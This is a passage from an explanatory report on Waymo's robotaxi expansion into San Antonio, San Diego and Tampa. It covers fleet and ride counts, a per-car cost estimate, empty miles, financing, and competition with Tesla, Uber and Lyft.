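Hatlestad argues that 3.9 miles is an easy distance for a bus or a bicycle, but riders who could have taken the bus would not necessarily have done so. Most people who take the bus because it is cheap will not switch to a car that costs nearly $20 a ride in the Bay Area. Those most likely to switch are people with more money, groups who can split the fare, and anyone facing a long wait late at night. In the Los Angeles survey, Waymo's users tended to be younger and better educated than other residents.

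Robotaxis could also bring passengers to public transport by covering the last mile or two from a station. Waymo says it has started giving credit towards future rides to people who connect a Waymo trip with public transport and pay with a Visa card. The scheme began in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company has promised it to other cities but has not named San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa. Some of the credit will go to people who would have taken the train anyway, so the number of rewards alone would not show that the scheme attracts new passengers.

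The service areas also limit the benefit because they cover central districts, where buses and trolleys tend to run most often. The people who most need a ride to a station often live further out.

Hatlestad wants the state to charge robotaxis for empty miles and to publish where they stop and for how long. The charge would address traffic better than a flat fee per ride, because it would encourage Waymo to keep its cars close to the next passenger. A fair charge would also have to apply to Uber and Lyft, whose drivers might end up paying it. The case for publishing the data is simpler. Waymo already tells California's utilities commission where trips start and end, but it has had those details redacted as confidential, so San Diego's transit agency cannot use them to check whether the cars are bringing riders to its trolleys or competing with them.

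## How does the opening fit Waymo's growth and the competition?

San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa are three of the 15 American metropolitan areas where Waymo carries the public, but together they have only about 4% of its cars. The October opening therefore expanded Waymo's service area more than its number of rides. Tesla began carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Antonio on 9 November, less than four weeks after Waymo's opening there.

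### How many cities does Waymo serve?

Waymo counted ten metropolitan areas in February, when San Antonio got its first public riders. Nashville became the eleventh in April, and Waymo reported a total of 14 on 1 September, after adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Las Vegas followed on 14 September (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). That makes 15, and Herger (2026) gave the same total on 20 October in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*.

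Herger's earlier counts were less consistent. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gave the total as 13 on 1 September, but its table listed 14 areas, and it added that the total was really 15 with San José. The total rose to 16 in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026). Counting San José separately explains the difference between 15 and 16. The better figure is 15, because Waymo has merged its San Francisco Bay Area zones.

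In at least 13 of the 15 cities, anyone can ride without first joining an interest list. These are the three October cities plus Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Orlando, Nashville, Dallas and Houston. In September, Waymo was still inviting Denver riders in stages. Herger describes Las Vegas as open to the general public from its first day, but in August Waymo was still asking people there to register their interest, so that service may also have started with invitations.

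Waymo has blurred this distinction. In July, it described "over 10 cities" where anyone could download the app and hail a car, but it had dropped its lists in only eight by then. It was probably counting all eleven cities that had public rides of some kind.

Most of the growth since 14 October has been in places Waymo already served. It extended its Las Vegas service to the airport (McCarthy, *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*). On 27 October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas, including San Diego (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). None of it was in San Antonio or Tampa. San Diego's zone now runs north through Clairemont and University City to La Jolla. Most drivers would take the freeway from downtown to La Jolla, so a Waymo on ordinary streets will probably be much slower.

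### How many cars does Waymo have?

Safety recalls give the best public counts of Waymo's fleet because a software fault can affect every car that runs the same system. The flood recall in May covered all 3,791 of Waymo's driverless cars, and the construction-zone recall in June covered 3,871.

These totals include cars under repair or not yet carrying passengers, so fewer are on the street at any one time. A recall can also cover only part of the fleet, as the school bus recall did in December 2025, when it included only cars with the fifth-generation system.

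| Date | Cars | Rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 (fifth generation only) | 450,000 |
| February 2026 | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| March 2026 | | 500,000 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | 315,000 (California only) |
| September 2026 | at least 3,800 | 357,000 (California only) |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | |

The two ride figures for 2025 come from InsideEVs, and the second is higher than the 400,000 Waymo gave in February. Waymo may have been using an older or more cautious number, so the apparent fall in rides is probably not real.

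The fleet grew by 617 cars between the June and November recalls, or about 28 a week. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim aim of 8,000 by the end of 2026. To grow from 4,488 cars to 8,000 in the last six weeks of the year, Waymo would need to add almost 600 a week. That looks out of reach unless thousands of finished cars are waiting to enter service. The 2027 target requires about 270 a week, nearly ten times the recent pace.

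The distance driven has grown more steadily. Waymo's total for the five cities in its safety data rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March to 271.3 million at the end of June, an increase of almost 4 million miles a week.

#### The share in the three cities

The Bloomberg table of cars and territory reproduced in Herger's September article lists only "dozens" of cars each for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Local reporters also put the San Antonio fleet at a few dozen that month. The last column below uses 50 as an assumed value for "dozens".

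| Area | Cars | Square miles | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | more than 900 | more than 120 | 7.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | more than 1,200 | more than 330 | 3.6 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Houston | more than 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 | 1.0 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 | 1.0 |
| San Antonio | dozens | more than 60 | 0.8 |

Riders in the three cities therefore have far fewer cars nearby than riders in Los Angeles. The extension to La Jolla will spread San Diego's cars more thinly unless Waymo has added more.

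If the three cities kept their 4% share in a fleet of 20,000 cars, they would have about 800 between them. That would be enough for the "hundreds" that Waymo's spokesman promised San Antonio in February. But according to Herger, Waymo is also preparing to launch in about a dozen more American cities and ten other countries, and all of them will need cars.

### Is Waymo close to a million rides a week?

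Waymo aimed to pass 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, and it will probably miss that target. Its last nationwide figure was 500,000, in March. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses more recent data from California's regulator, which cover only that state. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak, in April.

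The Bay Area and Los Angeles had about 2,100 cars in the September table, so each car gave about 170 rides a week. If Waymo's other cars were just as busy, the whole fleet of 3,800 would have given about 650,000 rides a week. If the cars outside California were half as busy, the total would have been about 500,000.

Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, is too high. It assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, but all of California had 1.53 million in its busiest month. The 1.4 million probably covered the whole state.

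At 170 rides per car, Waymo would need about 5,900 cars in service to reach a million rides a week. The 4,488 cars in the November recall would provide about 760,000, even if all of them were in service. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa can't make up much of the difference, since 150 cars would provide about 20,000 rides a week at the national average of 130 per car.

The new pause in freeway rides may also reduce demand. During the previous pause, California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and recovered after freeway trips returned. Hubbard notes the timing fits, though this does not prove the pause caused the fall.

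### Can one car pay for itself?

A busy car can probably earn more than it costs to run, but Waymo does not publish enough data to confirm this. The example below uses California's figures for July to September, when Waymo's cars gave 4.08 million rides and drove 33.3 million miles. Dividing those totals among 2,100 cars gives about 21 rides and 172 miles per car per day. The example also uses last winter's average Bay Area fare of $19.69.

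| Item | Dollars per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 413 | 21 rides at $19.69, assuming the Bay Area fare applies across California |
| Vehicle and sensors | −66 | Assumption: $120,000 spread over five years |
| Electricity | −17 | Assumption: 0.4 kWh a mile at $0.25 per kWh |
| Tyres and repairs | −17 | Assumption: $0.10 a mile |
| Cleaning and charging staff | −45 | Assumption: 1.5 hours at $30 |
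| Remote staff | −17 | One worker per ten cars, as estimated earlier. Assumption: 40 hours a week at $30 |
| Depot space | −20 | Assumption |
| Insurance | −20 | Assumption |
| Card fees and customer support | −21 | Assumption: 5% of fares |
| Left over | 190 | |

On these assumptions, the car would bring in about $69,000 a year more than it cost. The fare affects this result more than the purchase price does. If the car cost $200,000, it would still make about $146 a day after costs, but at half the fare it would only about break even. S&P Global thinks a large-scale service would have to charge $1 a mile, which would cover less than half of the costs.

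A car in San Antonio might also barely cover its costs. If it gave 15 rides a day at $14 each (both numbers are guesses), it would take in $210 a day and cost about $203. Waymo has no strong financial reason to send hundreds of cars there before demand grows, unless it wants to keep riders away from Tesla.

#### Empty miles and remote help

In California, 47.9% of the miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new territory. In the example, electricity and wear for 82 empty miles cost about $16 a day. The larger cost is the fares the car could have earned in that time.

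The same data give a rare measure of how often the cars need human help. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times during the quarter, which is about four times per 100 rides and less than once a day for each car. This count appears to include only stops, so it may leave out questions that staff answered while a car kept moving. The rate per mile did not change between the two quarters, so empty driving also adds to the work of remote staff.

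#### Who pays for the expansion?

The example leaves out the cost of engineers, mapping, simulation and the months of testing before a city opens. A surplus of $69,000 on each of 4,488 cars would come to about $310 million a year, roughly enough to pay 1,000 engineers at an assumed $300,000 each. Waymo could therefore lose money as a company even if each car earned a surplus.

Alphabet has long combined Waymo's results with those of unrelated businesses in a segment called Other Bets. Investors can see the segment's loss but not how much of it comes from Waymo or from any one city.

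Waymo recently borrowed $5 billion, in October according to DiMauro and in September according to Stumpf. Both link the loan to the expansion. At the assumed $120,000 each, 16,000 more cars would cost about $1.9 billion, so the loan could cover them and leave money for depots and chargers. Waymo has to repay the loan, unlike money from shareholders, even if the new cities don't turn a profit.

### Tesla in San Antonio

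In late October, Tesla named San Antonio, Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville as its next four markets, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026). It started carrying passengers in San Antonio less than two weeks later, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026).

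Tesla's robotaxis in San Antonio probably have no Tesla employee on board. DoNews' *特斯拉Robotaxi服务落地圣安东尼奥* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, calls the service unsupervised and says it uses the Model Y SUV rather than the purpose-built Cybercab. Schock (2026) writes in *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*, a German retelling of an Electrek report, that Tesla reports unsupervised rides in all eight of its cities. Both articles rely on Tesla's description, and neither includes a passenger's account.

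Tesla's advertised zone covers about 274 square miles, from Loop 1604 in the north to just south of downtown. Schock puts Waymo's at 59 square miles. But Tesla's app does not accept trips everywhere inside its boundary. Koby Pierce, a Tesla fan, tested the app in four other Texas cities and found that the usable area was 22% to 41% smaller than advertised. Electrek therefore expects 160 to 210 usable square miles in San Antonio, which would still be about three times Waymo's area. The airport is inside Tesla's boundary, but Tesla reportedly does not serve it.

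It is unclear how many cars Tesla has in San Antonio. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that counts robotaxis, had recorded none there by the morning of the launch. It listed 666 Tesla robotaxis nationwide and more than 4,000 for Waymo. DoNews reports over 300 Cybercabs in Austin alone, which would leave an average of about 50 cars for each of Tesla's other seven cities, though San Antonio may have had fewer in the first weeks.

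A larger zone is less useful if it has few cars. If each company had 25 free cars, the nearest Waymo would be about three minutes away, as estimated earlier, and the nearest Tesla more than five. A visitor flying into San Antonio would do better with Waymo's app. Someone who lives in the northern suburbs, outside Waymo's zone, may only be able to use Tesla.

Tesla also has a much shorter driverless record than Waymo. It offered no unsupervised rides in any city at the start of 2026, and Waymo's crash figures don't show how safe Tesla's cars are. San Antonio's council has no more power over Tesla than over Waymo.

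### Who else competes in San Diego and Tampa?

Tesla's October list of new markets included neither San Diego nor Tampa. Five of Tesla's eight cities appear to be in Texas, and it is unclear whether Tampa is one of the other three. It is also unclear whether any other robotaxi company has firm plans for San Diego or Tampa.

A rival is much more likely to launch unexpectedly in Tampa, where it would need no driverless permit, than in San Diego, where Waymo waited almost nine months between its first and last state approvals.

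For now, Waymo's main competitors in San Diego and Tampa are Uber and Lyft, whose drivers can use the freeways and reach the airports. Elsewhere they are also its partners. Uber handles Waymo's bookings in Austin and Atlanta, and Waymo plans to offer rides through Lyft in Nashville. In these two cities, Waymo has to attract riders to its own app, but it doesn't have to share the fare with a booking partner.
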